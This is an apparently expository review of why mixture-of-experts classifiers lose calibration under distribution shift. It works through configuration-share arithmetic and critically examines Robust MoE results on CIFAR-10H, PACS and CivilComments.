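With soft routing, several experts get positive weight on the same image. An expert's calibration then has to account for the weights, so an image on which the expert has weight 0.25 counts as a quarter of an image. Wong and colleagues show that if every expert is calibrated in this sense, the model's average probability matches the overall frequency of the outcome. Calibration requires more, because the match has to hold at each confidence level separately.

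An image's configuration is the complete set of router weights and expert predictions for that image. Different configurations can produce the same confidence. For example, two experts with equal weights and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 give a confidence of 0.80, and so do two experts with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50.

Suppose the model assigns confidence 0.80 to a set of images and is right on 90% of those with the first configuration and 70% of those with the second. If the two configurations are equally common in the set, the model is right on 80% of the images and looks perfectly calibrated. If the first configuration falls to 20% of the set and the second rises to 80%, the accuracy falls to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%. The confidence is still 0.80, so the model is now overconfident by 0.06, although its prediction for each image has not changed.

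The general result has the same form. If m(s) is how often the model is right with configuration s, then among images with confidence p,

accuracy − p = Σ_s share(s) · (m(s) − p),

where share(s) is the configuration's share of those images in the new data. For the example, this gives 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.06. Calibration survives every possible change in the shares only if m(s) = p for every configuration. That is a demanding condition. A mixture of four experts on CIFAR-10 has four weights and 40 expert probabilities per image, so hardly any two images share a configuration, and the model's confidence would have to be correct for each one.

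### Calibrated experts that disagree

The argument starts from calibrated experts and a calibrated mixture, but with two classes, both can hold exactly only if the experts never disagree. Let Y be 1 if a picture shows a cat and 0 if it shows a dog. Calibrated experts imply that the average of Y · f equals the average of Σ_k r_k f_k². A calibrated mixture implies that it equals the average of f². The difference between the two is the average of

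Σ_k r_k (f_k − f)²,

which is zero only if every expert with positive weight gives the same probability as the mixture. This is a weighted version of the result from Rahaman and Thiery that calibrated ensemble members produce an underconfident average as soon as they disagree. Wong and colleagues consider calibration most fragile where experts disagree, but a mixture of disagreeing calibrated experts is already miscalibrated on the original data.

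A mixture can still fail in the way they describe even when its experts agree. In the invented example below, the three groups of pictures are the same size, and both experts always give "cat" a probability of 0.80.

| Group | Weight of expert 1 | Weight of expert 2 | Share that are cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 75% |

Over all the pictures, 80% are cats, so the mixture is calibrated. Each expert is calibrated too, because 80% of the pictures it receives are cats, from (0.5 × 90% + 1 × 75%) / 1.5. If group A shrinks to 20% of the pictures and the other two groups grow to 40% each, only 78% are cats, and each expert is also off by two points on the pictures it receives. Whenever a shift makes the mixture's probabilities too high or too low on average, at least one expert must have lost its calibration. The formula for the shares still holds,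 because it doesn't depend on whether the experts are calibrated.

### The same failure without a router

Any classifier gives the same confidence to many different images, so changing the mix of images can break the calibration of a single network too. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, the accuracy at a given confidence stays the same if and only if the average true probability over the images with that confidence stays the same.

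Their illustration has a single number x as input. The model gives the first class a probability of 1 − 0.25x², while the true probability is 1 − 0.5|x|. The inputs cluster around −0.5 before the shift and around 0.5 after it. The model gives 0.75 at both x = −1 and x = 1, and the true probability is 0.5 at both, so the shift doesn't change the calibration error at that confidence. If the true probabilities at the two points had been 0.4 and 0.6, the shift would have changed that error.

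*Robust Calibration with Multidomain Temperature Scaling* divides ImageNet-C into 76 sets, one for each combination of corruption and severity and one for clean images, and fits a single temperature on all of them together. The model is then much better calibrated on the pooled images than on the separate sets. Going from the full mixture to a single corruption changes only the proportions of the sets, which is the kind of shift that Wong and colleagues analyse, but the loss of calibration here can be explained without a router.

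The formula for the shares also applies to a deep ensemble, which is a soft-routed mixture with the same fixed weights for every image. Ensembles had the best NLL on corrupted images in most of the earlier comparisons, so a model that can fail this way in theory is not necessarily worse than a single network in practice.

### The test on ambiguous images

Wong and colleagues tested their argument with CIFAR-10H, a dataset with an average of about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset. An image counts as hard if fewer than 70% of its annotators chose the most common label. By this definition, 327 of the 10,000 images are hard.

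All the models used a small ResNet-18 trained from scratch on clean CIFAR-10 images. In the mixtures, the network's features go to four experts, each a single linear layer, and a two-layer router computes the weights. One version, MoCaE, gives each expert its own temperature before combining them. Another, FGR, is a training method designed to keep single networks calibrated under image corruption.

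The proposed training method, Robust MoE, gives more weight to the highest-loss images in each batch. At the setting used, an image's weight is proportional to 1/p², where p is the probability the mixture gives to the true class. An image with p = 0.2 counts about 20 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Training uses the ordinary loss for the first 20 of the 50 epochs, because early losses mostly reflect the random initialization.

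A variant called Robust Filtered keeps the ordinary loss on all images and adds the reweighted loss only for those where routing seems to matter. These are images where the mixture does worse than its best expert or the experts clearly disagree. The table shows means over five random seeds, with ECE computed using 15 equal-width bins.

| Model | Accuracy, all | ECE, all | Accuracy, hard | ECE, hard | ECE, hard, after temperature scaling |
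|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.2% | 0.054 | 64.8% | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| Plain mixture | 92.0% | 0.055 | 63.7% | 0.281 | 0.262 |
| Each expert calibrated (MoCaE) | 92.0% | 0.049 | 63.7% | 0.262 | 0.241 |
| FGR | 91.9% | 0.051 | 64.3% | 0.262 | 0.243 |
| Robust MoE | 90.4% | 0.090 | 61.2% | 0.074 | 0.115 |
| Robust Filtered | 91.0% | 0.013 | 62.4% | 0.122 | 0.139 |

Calibrating the experts separately barely helped on the hard images, as expected from the argument. Robust MoE cut the ECE on these images from 0.281 to 0.074. With only 327 images, even a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences were spread evenly between 0.2 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, so most of the 0.074 could be due to chance.

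Robust MoE raised the ECE on all images from 0.055 to 0.090 and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 90.4%. Its mean confidence on all images was 0.80, well below its accuracy. On the hard images, its mean confidence was 0.63, close to its accuracy of 61%, while the plain mixture had a mean confidence of 0.91 and an accuracy of 64%. Robust MoE's generally lower confidence explains part of its better calibration on the hard images, but not all of it. With a temperature fitted on clean validation images, its ECE on all images fell to 0.036. On the hard images, its ECE was then 0.115, less than half that of any baseline.

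Robust Filtered had the lowest ECE on all images, 0.013, and lost one point of accuracy. Its filter selects images on which the mixture does worse than its best expert, and a loss difference of one millionth is enough. A weighted average of the experts' probabilities can't exceed the largest of them, so the mixture almost always does slightly worse. The filter therefore probably lets most images through, and the ordinary loss that the method keeps may account for much of its better balance.

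The experiment shows that the training method works, but it is weak evidence that routing caused the problem. The single network, which has no router, had almost the same ECE on the hard images as the plain mixture (0.276 against 0.281, with standard errors of about 0.02). Wong and colleagues did not test a hard-routed model, so the theory's central contrast remains untested. They also did not train the single network with their reweighted loss, although that loss needs only the final probabilities.

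Choosing hard images may also break the theorem's main assumption, that only the shares change and m(s) stays the same. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found, also with CIFAR-10H, that the images classifiers get wrong tend to be those people disagree on. Among images with the same configuration, classifiers probably get the ambiguous ones wrong more often, so selecting those would lower m(s).

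Results were similar on the other two datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and each test uses a style absent from training. The plain mixture had a slightly higher ECE than the single network on paintings (0.141 against 0.128) but a lower one on sketches (0.183 against 0.217). Robust MoE cut the ECE on sketches to 0.033 with no real change in accuracy. On paintings, it cut the ECE to 0.088 but lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 69.2%. CivilComments is a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not. On comments that mention demographic groups, Robust MoE reduced the ECE from 0.108 to 0.037 without losing accuracy, while the single network's ECE was 0.105.

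### From reweighted images to corrupted ones

CIFAR-10-C differs from the shifts in the theorem because corruption alters the images. A noisy picture may produce the same configuration as some clean picture but be much harder to classify. Suppose that fog lowers the accuracy of the two configurations in the earlier example from 90% and 70% to 75% and 55%. If their shares remain equal, the accuracy at confidence 0.80 is 65%, so the model is overconfident by 0.15. If the shares also move to 20% and 80%, the accuracy is 59%, and the change in shares accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.21 gap. Heavy corruption can also produce configurations that never occurred in training, which the theorem does not cover.

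Dong and colleagues' condition covers CIFAR-10-C to the extent that the dataset counts as covariate shift. Most networks fail the condition, with or without a router, because their accuracy at a given confidence falls when images are corrupted. The relevant question for routed models is therefore whether routing increases or reduces this loss of calibration.

V-MoE's experts output activations instead of class probabilities, so calibration is not defined for an individual expert. Even with K = 1, V-MoE is not hard-routed in the theorem's sense, because the patches of one image can go to different experts. As in an ordinary ViT, many internal states of V-MoE lead to the same final confidence.

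The road-scene mixture of Pavlitska and colleagues is much closer to the theory, since its gate weights class probabilities. Under corruption, the equal-weight average of its two networks often had a lower ECE and Brier score than the gated mixture. This would be expected if weights learned on clean images suit corrupted ones badly. But an equal average also tends to lower confidence more than a gate that favours one network, and that alone would help on corrupted images.

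### Larger models

Wong and colleagues used mixtures with only four experts to separate the effect of combining predictions from those of size and architecture. They expect the problem to persist in larger models, and perhaps get worse, because it comes from averaging with variable weights, not from model size. Large sparse models have more experts that overlap in more ways, so a shift can reweight more configurations.

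The damage also depends on which configurations the shift favours. By the formula above, calibration suffers only if they are wrong in the same direction. If the shift favours both overconfident and underconfident configurations, their errors cancel, and this could happen more easily when there are many configurations.

Existing results on larger mixtures don't settle the matter. *Variational Routing* cut the ECE of Granite, a routed language model, from 0.252 to 0.015. The router can therefore strongly affect calibration in a large model, but the test questions came from the same source as the training data. On clean street-scene images, Pavlitska and colleagues found nearly the same ECE with two, five and ten experts (0.019, 0.020 and 0.019). Wong and colleagues propose testing their prediction next on large sparse models, including generative ones.
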